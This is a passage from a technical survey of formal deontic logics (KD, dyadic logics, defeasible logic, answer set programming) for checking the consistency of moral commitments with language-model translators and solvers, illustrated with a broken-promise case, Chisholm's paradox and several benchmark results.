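| All 103, GPT-4o | 39.81 | 77.67 | 51.46 | 74.76 |
| All 103, DeepSeek | 42.72 | 76.70 | 60.19 | 61.17 |

KD did best overall with both models and needed the fewest rewrites. First-order logic did best on common sense and worst by far on bioethics. On bioethics, DDL_CJ beat KD by only 39 cases to 36 with GPT-4o, and KD was ahead by one case with DeepSeek. The dyadic logics were also harder to write. With DeepSeek, 19.4% of DDL_CJ attempts had syntax errors, compared with 3.9% for first-order logic.

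Some of KD's lead over first-order logic may come from how the researchers set up the translations. For KD, they told the model to use one atom for each action, while the first-order version described events in much more detail, which leaves more to go wrong in a proof. Both models were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in January 2026, so newer ones might do better and the gaps between logics might differ.

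A more serious limitation for consistency checking is that an attempt counted as a success if the prover found a proof of some version of the argument, even if the model had added new moral premises. In the case of the feverish patient, the original explanation was that his refusal did not express an autonomous decision, so it was no longer a reason against treatment. Only DDL_CJ led to a proof, after GPT-4o added that the duty to promote wellbeing *takes precedence* when a refusal is not autonomous. This premise implies that the refusal still counts against treatment but is outweighed, whereas according to the original explanation it did not count at all. Such rewriting helps to complete an argument, but in a consistency check it could attribute to the patient's doctor a principle that the doctor does not hold.

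The experiment therefore shows that KD and DDL_CJ are workable targets for translating moral arguments, but none of its cases tested which logic correctly determines whether a person's commitments are consistent.

### The formal language and the model's accuracy

Even where two formal languages could express the same problem, a model may write one of them better. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, had seven language models translate logic puzzles into four formal languages and counted how often the solver then gave the right answer. On two sets of computer-generated puzzles, average accuracy was:

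- 45.83% for Pyke, a language of if–then rules
- 53.94% for answer set programming (ASP), another rule language
- 60.36% for first-order logic in the notation of NLTK, a Python library
- 65.29% for first-order logic in standard notation

The ranking of the formal languages varied between models. Llama-8B averaged 54.94% with NLTK's notation and 6.78% with ASP, but ASP gave the best average for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Many of the other differences were too small to be conclusive. Some errors were specific to one language. For example, ASP has two kinds of negation, and models sometimes combined them in a way its syntax doesn't allow.

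The last two entries in the list are notations for the same logic, and the same prover solved both. For DeepSeek-8B, changing only the notation raised average accuracy from 15.77% to 33.15%. The puzzles were much simpler than moral arguments and most of the models were small, so the exact figures mean little for Ana's case. But the difference is a reason to choose the notation separately from the logic. The person's views about obligation should determine whether the logic includes D or aggregation. If a model makes mistakes in the notation the solver requires, it can write the formulas in a more familiar one, and a short program can convert them, as Beiser and colleagues did for standard first-order notation.

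## Rules with exceptions: defeasible logic and answer set programming

The formula p → O(k) is stricter than what most people mean when they say that you ought to keep your promises (C1). In classical logic, a true conditional stays true when more conditions are added to its "if" part. So the formula entails that if Ana promised, she ought to attend even if the cyclist is in danger or her host has since released her from the promise.

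In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross describes prima facie duties as "things that tend to be our duty". According to *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)*, they include keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, doing good and not doing harm. Giving Ana's prima facie duty its own atom made her Z3 file consistent, but the file then had no way to derive what she actually ought to do from her prima facie duties. It needs a rule that turns a prima facie duty into an actual one unless something stronger overrides it.

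The exceptions can be written into the formula, as in (p ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬r) → O(k), where r means that the host released her, but the list of exceptions has no clear end. The host might also have extracted the promise by threats or lied about the occasion. A solver also can't derive O(k) from p alone, because r might be true, so it needs ¬d and ¬r as premises. People usually assume that there is no exception until they learn of one. A logic that allows this is *nonmonotonic*, which means that a new premise can remove an old conclusion.

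### Defeasible deontic logic

One nonmonotonic logic designed for duties is defeasible deontic logic. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, who use it to translate an Australian telecommunications code, write its rules in the form r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c. Here r is a label, the a's are conditions and c is the conclusion, which can be an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. A *superiority relation* lists which rule prevails when two rules conflict. Ana's case might look like this:

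- r₁: promised ⇒ O(attend)
- r₂: danger, cannot do both ⇒ O(¬attend)
- r₂ > r₁

The second rule combines C2 with F3. A rule that concluded only O(help) would not conflict with r₁, because in this logic rules conflict only when they reach opposite conclusions about the same act.

To prove a conclusion, you need a rule for it whose conditions hold. For every rule for the opposite conclusion, you also need to show either that its conditions don't hold or that a stronger applicable rule for your conclusion defeats it. Here, r₂ supports O(¬attend), and its conditions hold. The only opposing rule, r₁, also applies, but r₂ is stronger, so Ana ought not to attend. O(attend) can't be proved because nothing defeats r₂. If nobody had been hurt, r₂ would not apply and r₁ would give Ana a duty to attend.

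Without the line r₂ > r₁, neither obligation is provable. Two clashing duties would produce a contradiction in KD, but defeasible logic derives neither of them. A consistency checker that only looks for contradictions would therefore miss the clash, so it should also look for pairs of applicable rules that block each other.

*A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning* (Dennis and Perea del Olmo, 2021) also uses strict rules, which have no exceptions, and *defeaters*, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. In its Covid-19 example, unvaccinated people ought not to go to work. A defeater blocks this conclusion for key workers, but it doesn't follow that they ought to go. Similarly, a host's release removes Ana's duty to attend without giving her a duty to stay away.

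Their second example shows how exceptions can have exceptions. Mrs A., an 88-year-old with severe anaemia, refuses an examination that might save her life. Under their rules, a refusal blocks the doctor's duty to examine and treat her, but anaemia is a reason to think that she is not in her right mind, in which case her refusal doesn't count. The program therefore concludes that the doctor ought to examine and treat her, obtain consent and consult her next of kin. If she has recorded her refusal in a living will, the doctor has none of these duties. The rule that anaemia makes a patient's refusal doubtful decides whether her wishes count, even though it looks like a medical fact, and many people who accept the other rules would reject it.

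### Answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) handles exceptions in a more general rule language. Here is a version of C1:

```
ought(attend) :- promised, not excused.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) explain in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that such a rule gives its conclusion when `promised` is true and `excused` can safely be assumed false. This use of `not` is *default negation*. ASP also has *strong negation*, written with a minus sign. `not excused` means that nothing in the program establishes an excuse, whereas `-excused` means that the program establishes that there is none. A rule with nothing before the `:-` is a *constraint*. For example, `:- attend, help.` rules out any solution in which Ana does both.

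The solver returns *answer sets*, also called stable models. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, give the standard definition, which for programs like Ana's amounts to this test:

1. Guess a set of conclusions.
2. Delete every rule that contains `not x` for some x in the guess.
3. Delete the remaining `not` conditions, but keep the rest of those rules.
4. Derive everything that follows from what is left. If the result is exactly the guess, and it breaks no constraint, the guess is an answer set.

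Suppose the program contains the rule above, the fact `promised` and the rule `excused :- danger.` The guess {promised, ought(attend)} passes, since step 3 leaves `ought(attend) :- promised.` If we add the fact `danger`, the guess {promised, ought(attend), danger} fails because the program also derives `excused`, which is not in the guess. The guess {promised, danger, excused} passes because step 2 deletes the rule about attending, so adding `danger` has removed Ana's obligation.

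### How a conflict shows up

The clearest sign of a conflict is a program with no answer set. This happens if the program contains C1 without exceptions, the fact that Ana promised, and C3 as `-ought(attend)`, because no answer set can contain both an atom and its strong negation. But a program can lack answer sets for other reasons. A program containing only the rule `a :- not a.` has none, although the corresponding classical formula, ¬a → a, is true whenever a is true. A missing answer set is therefore weaker evidence of a contradiction than `unsat` from Z3.

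A conflict can also produce several answer sets:

```
ought(attend) :- promised, not ought(help).
ought(help) :- danger, not ought(attend).
```

If both conditions hold, Ana ought to attend in one answer set and ought to help in the other. *Credulous* reasoning accepts a conclusion that holds in at least one answer set, and *sceptical* reasoning accepts only conclusions that hold in all of them. Credulous reasoning from these principles therefore accepts C3, but sceptical reasoning does not. If the translator adds C3 to the program as a fact, the solver discards the first answer set and returns only the second. The principles then appear to have settled the matter, although the added verdict did so. It is safer to run the principles without the verdicts first and count the answer sets.

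The remaining sign is a penalty. A *weak constraint*, written `:~`, is one that an answer set may break at a cost. According to *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), solvers look for the answer sets with the lowest total penalty. In this program, the first line lets Ana do at most one of the two things:

```
{ attend; help } 1.
:~ promised, not attend. [1, promise]
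:~ danger, not help. [5, danger]
```

Attending the dinner has a penalty of 5, helping the cyclist has a penalty of 1 and doing neither has a penalty of 6, so the solver selects helping. The remaining penalty of 1 is for the broken promise, which fits Ross's view that an outweighed duty still counts for something. But the numbers are invented, and if every promise has a weight of 1, they imply that six dinner promises outweigh the duty to help the cyclist.

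### Ana's commitments with an exception

Few people could put numbers on their duties, but many would accept that helping someone in serious danger comes before an ordinary promise. The following program adds this as an exception to C1, labelled E1:

```
promised.                                       % F1
danger.                                         % F2
cannot_do_both.                                 % F3

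ought(attend) :- promised, not exception.       % C1
ought(help) :- danger.                          % C2
exception :- ought(help), cannot_do_both.       % E1

-ought(attend).                                 % C3
:- ought(attend), ought(help), cannot_do_both.  % D1
```

The last line, D1, stands in for KD's principles about obligation by ruling out two duties that Ana cannot fulfil together. The program has exactly one answer set. C2 gives Ana a duty to help, and since she cannot both help and attend, E1 creates an exception to C1. The program therefore never derives a duty to attend, so nothing contradicts C3 or violates D1. It represents all six original sentences without contradiction.

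C1 still imposes duties despite the exception. If F2 is deleted, no exception applies, so C1 gives Ana a duty to attend. This conflicts with C3, and the program has no answer set. That is the right result, because if nobody had been hurt, a person who holds C1 should not say that Ana had no duty to go.

### The price of exceptions

E1 was not among the person's commitments. A translator free to add exceptions can make almost any set of commitments pass the consistency check. If every principle has a condition such as `not exception`, the translator can switch off each principle wherever it conflicts with a verdict, and an answer set will exist as long as the facts and verdicts don't contradict each other. Suppose Ana had missed the dinner because there was a good film on, and the person still thought she did nothing wrong. The rule `exception :- good_film.` would remove that contradiction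 just as well as E1 removed the first.

An exception is therefore a moral commitment, and the person needs to endorse it, like any other premise the translator adds. Someone who holds C1 as strictly as Kant did will reject E1, and the contradiction returns. Endorsing E1 means accepting a rule that applies to other cases too.

One such case is the babysitter who broke her promise to help at an accident. E1 cancels her duty to stay. If the person thinks she was wrong to leave, the translator can add the verdict as `:- not ought(stay).`, which requires the principles themselves to produce the duty. The program for her case then has no answer set. The person might reply that E1 should not apply when breaking the promise puts somebody else in danger. This is another exception, but the reason for it is not specific to babysitters, and the solver can test it against further verdicts. The exception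 for good films would be much harder to justify with a general principle that the same person would apply to promises made to them.

People also differ over which principles allow exceptions. If a translator writes every principle as a default, someone who believes torture is always wrong may appear to accept an exception they would reject.

### Ethical reasoners built by hand

Researchers were writing ethical principles as ASP programs long before language models could. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, encoded a dispute about whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. A program based on Aristotle, which chooses the least unjust action, treated both lying and murder as bad. Half the answer sets contained the lie and half contained the truth. Adding a preference for lying over murder left only answer sets containing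 the lie, but Ganascia acknowledges that the programmer had to add this preference "without any justification".

His program for Benjamin Constant, Kant's opponent in the dispute, used an exception: you needn't tell the truth to someone who doesn't deserve it. All its answer sets contained the lie, even though nobody had entered a preference between lying and denouncing a friend. But the program defines "doesn't deserve it" by whether the truth would lead to something worse than a lie, so the result still depends on such a preference, though the exception makes it less visible.

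*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) addresses the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five workmen. You can save them by diverting the train onto a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing an onlooker off a bridge into the train's path. Most people accept the first and reject the second. The *doctrine of double effect* explains the difference by forbidding you to use a bad effect as a means to a good one. It also requires the good effect to be at least as great as the bad one.

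An earlier program had encoded this doctrine by labelling the killing as intentional in the description of the case. Berreby and colleagues objected that this leaves the moral reasoning to the programmer. Their own program describes the case only in terms of what causes what, and a separate set of rules determines which actions are impermissible. Pushing the onlooker causes a fatal crash, and that crash prevents the one that would kill the five, so the program classifies the onlooker's death as a means. A constraint removes impermissible actions, and the only answer set left is the one in which you divert the train. If the numbers on the two tracks are reversed, diverting the train becomes impermissible too. A moral dilemma would leave the program with no answer set, because every available action would be wrong. A later paper by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, *A Declarative Modular Framework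 for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, extended the approach to a variety of ethical theories.

Separating facts from principles is good practice for consistency checks as well. If a translator writes "Ana wrongly broke her promise" as a single fact, the program contains the verdict before any principle applies.

Other early systems learned their priorities from examples. Dyoub and colleagues describe one called W.D., after Ross, and a medical adviser called MedEthEx, which learned from sample dilemmas when one action takes precedence over another. Learning from examples is an attractive way to find exceptions that people can't easily put into words. But priorities learned from a person's verdicts will tend to agree with those verdicts, so testing whether the person's views are consistent requires new verdicts.

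### Language models as ASP programmers

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) tested whether language models can write such programs themselves. A model wrote an ASP program for each problem, the solver clingo ran it, and the model read the output and either accepted the answer or revised the program. Across five models and six benchmarks, average accuracy was 51.3% for the models alone and 78.0% with ASP. Without revisions, average accuracy with ASP was only 54.6%.

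Ishay and Lee also replaced ASP with SMT, the type of solver to which Z3 belongs. Neither version had a reference guide in this comparison. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Model alone | With ASP | With SMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rules, sceptical questions | 59.0 | 92.9 | 35.8 |
| Default rules, credulous questions | 52.9 | 84.3 | 35.0 |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 84.7 | 82.1 | 60.1 |
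| Very large logic grid puzzles | 24.2 | 56.2 | 72.2 |

On default rules, SMT barely beat chance (33.3%). The models with SMT answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the sceptical questions, probably because the solver could not rule out exceptions. A translator can get around this by adding a formula that limits the exceptions to those listed, but ASP applies that limit automatically. The third row is the closest to a list of moral principles with a superiority relation, and there the models did slightly better without a solver.

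The errors that remained after revision are more worrying for a consistency check. In the grid and Sudoku puzzles, 104 of the 258 faulty final programs were unsatisfiable, although the puzzles had solutions. Each of these programs contained a contradiction that was not in the text. Ishay and Lee note that such programs are hard to debug, because the solver returns no answer set for the model to inspect. The models also accepted wrong answers, which made up from 5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 37% (DeepSeek V3) of the answers they approved.

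Models improve quickly at well-defined tasks of this kind. In *ASP-Bench*, Szeider (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 128 problems, including scheduling and logic puzzles, and let it test its programs with clingo as it worked. The agent solved every problem in every run. The same model had helped create the problems, which may have made them easier for it.

Ren and colleagues tested a different skill, working out answer sets without a solver, by giving 14 models ready-made ASP programs. The models averaged F1 scores of about 69% when judging whether a statement was true, false or unknown, and 65% when judging whether a proposed answer set was correct. They rejected correct answer sets about as often as they wrongly accepted sets with one fact missing. When they had to produce an answer set, they succeeded 23% of the time on artificial programs and 9% on classic programs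 from public sources. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better, but there is little reason to use a model for a step that a solver does reliably.

Another way to reduce errors is to use the language model for fewer steps. *Bridging Natural Language and ASP* (Hite, Saud and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simplify the sentences and list the facts. A separate parser then turns each sentence into a graph of its meaning, and ordinary code builds the constraints from these graphs. The system solved both of its example puzzles, but only after the researchers corrected one line by hand, because the parser had dropped the "not" from "Johan is not last in line". The same mistake in "Ana was not wrong to miss the dinner" would reverse C3.

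These results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on moral text. A logic puzzle has a known answer and contains all the facts needed to reach it, and benchmarks on default reasoning usually state the exceptions and priorities. Ishay and Lee leave open whether their method works on more ambiguous or open-ended material. "You ought to keep your promises" states no exceptions, so even a model that writes flawless ASP needs the person to say whether there are any.

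## Obligations that arise from wrongdoing, and other deontic paradoxes

An exception cancels a duty, so if helping the cyclist is an exception to the duty to keep promises, Ana does nothing wrong by missing the dinner. Suppose instead that she had stayed at home to watch a film. Her duty to attend would still have applied, and most people would say that she owes her host an apology for violating it. A duty that applies because someone has violated another duty is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologize", and points out that most of us sometimes neglect our duties and that what we do next still matters. Such obligations are known to be hard to formalize, because the obvious translation of a consistent view can be contradictory.

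### Chisholm's four sentences

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard example in 1963. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) gives it with the usual formulas. Here g stands for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

1. Jones ought to go: O(g)
2. It ought to be true that he tells them if he goes: O(g → t)
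3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O(¬t)
4. He doesn't go: ¬g

The English sentences describe an ordinary situation, but in KD the formulas lead to a contradiction in three steps:

5. O(t), from 1 and 2 by axiom K.
6. O(¬t), from 3 and 4.
7. ¬(O(t) ∧ O(¬t)), by axiom D.

A solver running KD would return "unsatisfiable" and list all four sentences as conflicting. Dropping D would not help much, because O(t) and O(¬t) would then make everything obligatory, a result called deontic explosion.

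The formulas for sentences 2 and 3 have different shapes. In the first, O covers the whole conditional, and in the second it covers only the part after the arrow. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, consider whether changing one of them would solve the problem. They require a translation to be consistent and also to keep the sentences independent, since in English none of the four follows from any other. Both changes restore consistency but destroy independence:

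- If sentence 2 becomes g → O(t), it follows from sentence 4. A classical conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so ¬g entails g → O(t). It also entails g → O(¬t).
- If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so no acceptable world can be a counterexample to "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them". For the same reason, O(¬g → t) follows too.

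The second change is worse for a consistency check. Sentence 3 was supposed to specify what Jones should do if he stays at home, but the formula cannot do that, because O(g) alone implies both the formula and its opposite.

### Narrow and wide scope

The formula a → O(b) gives the obligation *narrow scope*, and O(a → b) gives it *wide scope*. With narrow scope, O(b) follows if a is true, whereas with wide scope it follows if a is obligatory. You can comply with a wide-scope obligation by making a false. Take "If you drink, you ought not to drive." On the wide reading, you must not both drink and drive, so you can comply by staying sober. On the narrow reading, you have a duty not to drive once you have drunk.

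English grammar doesn't reliably show which reading a speaker means. "It ought to be that if you keep your promise, you don't apologize" suggests wide scope, and "If you keep your promise, you ought not to apologize" suggests narrow scope, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two sentences don't obviously differ in meaning. Many principles, such as "You ought to keep your promises", contain no "if". The file for Ana's case translated this one as p → O(k), but O(p → k), which bans making a promise and then not keeping it, is also a natural translation.

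If both of Ana's principles have wide scope, her six sentences are jointly satisfiable in KD, because in some acceptable worlds she never made a promise and nobody got hurt. They would also be jointly satisfiable if she had skipped the dinner for a film, so the translation no longer captures what the promise requires of her. A translator can correct this by writing F1 as □p, meaning that nobody can now undo the promise. If obligations are closed under necessary consequence, □p makes p trivially obligatory, so O(k) follows and contradicts C3 again. The verdict therefore depends on the scope of "ought" and on whether the translator treats the past as fixed, and neither is explicit in the English.

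### Murder, letters, Samaritans and cake

Four other well-known paradoxes can arise from ordinary moral sentences. James Forrester's gentle murder paradox (1984) has the same structure as Chisholm's case but is simpler. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently, and he does murder him. In symbols, these are O(¬m), m → O(g) and m, where m means "Smith murders Jones" and g now means "Smith murders Jones gently". The last two imply O(g). A gentle murder is a murder, so closure then gives O(m), which contradicts O(¬m). The sentence "You shouldn't eat meat, but if you do, eat meat from animals that lived well" would lead to the same kind of contradiction. Rewriting its second half as a ban on meat from badly treated animals removes the contradiction, but that ban already follows from the ban on all meat.

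Ross's paradox comes from the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, not W. D. Ross. If you ought to mail a letter, O(m), then KD implies that you ought to mail it or burn it, O(m ∨ b). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who burns the letter and claims to have done at least one thing right. The same problem can arise from any plain duty, such as "You ought to return a lost wallet", O(r). Most people would deny that you ought to return the wallet or empty it. If a translator records that denial as ¬O(r ∨ e), the solver finds that it contradicts O(r).

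In the Good Samaritan paradox, Jones ought to help Smith, whom a thief has robbed. The translation O(h ∧ r), where h is "Jones helps Smith" and r is "a thief has robbed Smith", entails O(r), that the robbery ought to have happened. If the person whose commitments are being translated also believes that the robbery ought not to have happened, the translation makes their beliefs contradictory. The translator can avoid this by stating the robbery as a fact outside the operator, r ∧ O(h). The same problem and solution apply to other duties described by mentioning a wrong, such as "Ana ought to help the cyclist whom a driver knocked over".

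Free choice permission is different because KD is too weak here. "You may have cake or biscuits" normally means that you may have either, but P(c ∨ b) does not entail P(c). So "You may tell her the truth or say nothing" and "You must not say nothing" are consistent in KD, although most listeners would see a conflict. Adding the rule that P(a ∨ b) entails P(a) would make everything permitted if anything were, because KD already allows the step from P(b) to P(a ∨ b). It is safer to translate such a sentence as two permissions, P(t) ∧ P(s).

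### Conditional obligations and time

The most popular repair for Chisholm's case uses the dyadic operator to write sentences 2 and 3 as O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g). Jones goes and tells his neighbours in the best worlds overall, but he does not tell them in the best worlds where he stays at home. The four sentences are now consistent and independent.

The cost, as with Ana's promise, is that an actual obligation becomes harder to derive. There are two candidate rules:

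- *Deontic detachment*: from O(a) and O(b/a), infer O(b).
- *Factual detachment*: from a and O(b/a), infer O(b).

The first rule gives O(t) and the second gives O(¬t), so no consistent extension of KD can contain both. Loewer and Belzer compare a system by David Lewis, which has only the first rule, with one by Azizah al-Hibri, which has only the second. They object that Lewis's system describes what happens in ideal worlds, which may be irrelevant to Jones now that he has failed to go. Al-Hibri's system can derive his duty not to tell the neighbours, but it cannot express that he ever had a duty to tell them.

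They suggest that both duties are real but hold at different times. At first Jones ought to go and to tell his neighbours. Once it is settled that he will not go, he ought not to tell them. This explains Jones's case convincingly, but not every case involves a change over time. Gupta and colleagues mention a version in which there ought to be no dogs, there ought to be no warning sign if there are no dogs, there ought to be a sign if there are dogs, and there are dogs. All four statements can be true at the same moment.

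### Actual and ideal obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish two kinds of derived obligation in their logic, which performed well on bioethics in the experiment by Farjami and colleagues. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their system with the example of a promise to help a friend on Friday. You ought to keep the promise. If you keep it, you ought not to apologize on Saturday, and if you don't, you ought to apologize. In the example, you don't keep the promise.

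Besides Chisholm's contradiction, in KD these sentences also imply the *pragmatic oddity*. The duty to keep the promise and the duty to apologize combine into a single duty to keep your promise *and* apologize for breaking it. This is not a contradiction, but nobody would accept it as a consequence of their views.

In Carmo and Jones's logic, you *ideally* ought to keep the promise and not apologize, but you *actually* ought to apologize. The actual obligation depends on what is fixed given what you have decided to do, while the ideal one depends on what would still be fixed if you had decided differently. Because each kind of obligation has its own operator, the duties do not contradict each other and the pragmatic oddity does not follow.

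The encyclopedia objects that "ought" seems to have the same meaning in both conclusions in English. It also objects that if the actual obligation is the one that should guide you, you can change it too easily. Suppose you decide on Wednesday not to help your friend on Friday. Your actual obligation is then to apologize, although you could still change your mind and help. The second objection seems right about Wednesday but does not apply on Saturday, when it is too late to keep the promise. A translator using this logic should therefore treat a violation as fixed only when the agent can no longer avoid it.

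### Norms as rules instead of statements

Another approach starts from the view that norms are not true or false. People obey or disobey a command like "Pay the fine", and it is unclear what it would mean for the command to follow logically from other norms. *Input/output logic*, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents a norm as a pair of formulas, a condition and what is required when that condition holds. It takes the facts as input and gives the obligations as output.

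For Jones, the norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. With the input ¬g, the first pair produces g and the third produces ¬t. The second produces t only in versions of the logic that allow an output to serve as a new input, and those versions need a further restriction to avoid the clash between t and ¬t. Writing the norms as pairs makes it easy to see which inferences are in dispute.

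The drawback is greater for verdicts than for principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how "not", "and" or "it is believed that" could apply to statements about obligation in this framework, because an obligation is by definition an output. C3, the verdict that Ana had no obligation to attend, is the negation of such a statement, so it cannot simply be added to the list of norms. The program has to compute the output and then check whether "Ana attends" is in it.

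### The paradoxes in answer set programming

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use penalties instead of a full deontic logic. Their program guesses which actions are obligatory, which are forbidden and which the agent performs. It rejects any guess in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden. Each norm is a weak constraint. In their scheme, a duty to attend a dinner could take any of these forms:

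```
:~ -o(attend). [1:2]                  % plain duty
:~ -o(attend), not excused. [1:2]     % duty with an exception
:~ -do(attend), -o(apologize). [1:2]  % duty after a violation
```

The first line imposes a penalty if attending is not obligatory. The third imposes one if the agent doesn't attend and apologizing is not obligatory. In the brackets, 1 is the weight and 2 is the level, and no number of penalties at a lower level can outweigh one at a higher level. If helping someone in danger is on a higher level than keeping promises, it outweighs any number of dinner promises. In one test case, which resembles Ana's, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but a child needs to go to hospital. The solver returns one answer set, in which the only duty is to help the child.

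Hatschka and colleagues warn against treating a contrary-to-duty obligation as an exception. In their example, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. It would be wrong to translate this as "There may be a fence if it is white", because painting a forbidden fence white improves matters but still leaves the owner breaking the rule. A cottage by the sea is an exception, so it may have a fence of any colour.

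The encoding has a serious drawback for judging past actions. The program also rejects any guess in which an action is obligatory and the agent does not perform it. If Ana stays at home to watch a film, the answer set therefore cannot contain her duty to attend, and only the penalty records the violation. Hatschka and colleagues tested their method on a version of Pac-Man with rules against eating ghosts, including a requirement to pause for a move after eating one. Pac-Man ate an average of about 0.045 ghosts per game. An agent in a game mainly has to choose its next move, but people often want to know whether somebody did wrong. The researchers also note that every pair of duties has to be comparable in importance and that complicated norms can require very large programs.

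Gupta and colleagues encode obligations as hard constraints that stop applying once they are violated. Jones must go unless the program establishes that he doesn't. Given that he doesn't go, in the only answer set he stays at home and tells nobody. This is simple and gives the right advice, but the first obligation disappears once Jones violates it. If someone added that Jones was permitted to stay at home, which conflicts with sentence 1, the program would still have an answer set. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that O(a → b) and a → O(b) become the same constraint, so the translation also removes the distinction between wide and narrow scope.

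### What language models infer about duties

A model may translate "you must post the letter" into a logic but draw different inferences from the sentence than that logic allows. The October 2025 benchmark by Ozeki and colleagues covers such differences and the step from obligation to permission. It has 640 short inferences about obligation and permission, built from 11 patterns, and 480 syllogisms with rules such as "All first-year students must submit assignments". Some of the content agrees with common sense, some contradicts it and some is nonsense.

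GPT-4o scored highest of the five models. On the short inferences, it got 84.2% right when given only the question, 97.0% when the prompt included a solved example of each pattern, and 85.3% when it reasoned step by step. On the syllogisms, it got 78.3%, 92.3% and 85.9% right, respectively.

The answer key for the short inferences follows common intuition instead of KD on three patterns. It marks the step from "You may travel to Japan or France" to "You may travel to Japan" as valid, though it is invalid in KD. It marks as invalid the steps from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance" and from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie", though both are valid in KD. These patterns account for 160 of the 640 problems, so a flawless KD prover would score only 75%.

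On problems like Ross's letter, GPT-4o matched the answer key 40% of the time without examples and 100% with them. One of the examples was the letter itself, so the improvement probably shows that the model could follow a convention after seeing an example of it. Newer models would presumably do better overall, but they would face the same conflict between the logic and ordinary usage. A checker should therefore decide whether KD is suitable using the person's own judgments about such inferences, not a model's score.

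GPT-4o also scored 94.0% on short inferences with common-sense content but only 72.3% when the content contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". That could be a problem for people with unusual moral views.

### Article 16 of the EU AI Act

Legislation contains many contrary-to-duty obligations because lawmakers expect some people to break the law. Lawniczak's master's thesis, *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (2025), formalized parts of the EU AI Act in higher-order logic with the LogiKEy framework, including Article 16, which lists the duties of companies that provide high-risk AI systems. These companies must make sure that their systems meet the Act's requirements and take corrective action when a system doesn't.

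The automated provers derived a contradiction when Article 16 was translated into KD, but a model finder showed that all the formulas could be true together when it was translated into a dyadic logic. A company that trusted the first result might wrongly conclude that nobody can comply with the article, because the contradiction came from how KD handles conditional duties.

Lawniczak also extended the dyadic logic to represent who has each duty, which matters in a law that regulates several kinds of company. In one of the extensions, the model finder ran out of time on the same article. A checker should report a timeout as "unknown", because it is not evidence of a contradiction.

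### A worked case: "Do not lie; if you lie, own up"

Suppose a person accepts this principle and mentions that Tom lied to his sister. Let l stand for "Tom lies" and u for "Tom owns up to the lie". A translator might well produce:

- N1: O(¬l)
- N2: l → O(u)
- F1: l
- M1: □(u → l)

M1 means that Tom can own up to a lie only if he told one, which is true by the meaning of the words. To run this in Z3, the translator needs a way to represent O. An obligation in KD is something true in every acceptable world. These formulas impose obligations but never deny one, so a single acceptable world is enough for the test:

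```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const lie Bool)     ; Tom lies
(declare-const lie_ok Bool)  ; he lies in the acceptable world
(declare-const own_ok Bool)  ; he owns up in the acceptable world

(assert (! (not lie_ok)       :named N1))
(assert (! (=> lie own_ok)    :named N2))
(assert (! lie                :named F1))
(assert (! (=> own_ok lie_ok) :named M1))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
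```

The solver returns `unsat`, with all four lines in conflict. As in the gentle murder paradox, the reasoning is that Tom ought to own up, that he can do so only if he lied, and that he therefore ought to have lied.

Without M1, the solver returns `sat`, but in the acceptable world of its example assignment, `own_ok` is true and `lie_ok` is false, so Tom confesses to a lie he never told. Giving N2 wide scope, as O(l → u), makes the set satisfiable even with M1. But that formula follows from N1 alone, as does O(l → ¬u), "if you lie, don't own up".

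The correct reading keeps N1 and changes N2 to O(u/l). The file then needs two sample worlds instead of one. Tom doesn't lie in the best world overall, and he owns up in the best world where he has lied. M1 is true in both, and the solver returns `sat`. The report can now include the conclusions that Tom did wrong by lying and that, since he can't undo the lie, he ought to own up.

A translator can check this reading by asking the person, "If Tom lied and then owned up, did he still do something wrong?" If they say yes, N2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation. If they say no, they are treating the confession as an excuse for the lie, and N1 needs an exception. If they insist that N1 has no exceptions but also say that Tom had no duty to tell the truth because he owned up afterwards, they accept both O(¬l) and ¬O(¬l), and changing N2 cannot remove that contradiction.

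## Factual premises that connect moral commitments

The contradiction in the first translation of Tom's case depends on the fact that he lied. If he never lied, the other three lines can all be true. Similarly, many moral conflicts arise only when something happens that makes two unrelated commitments both apply.

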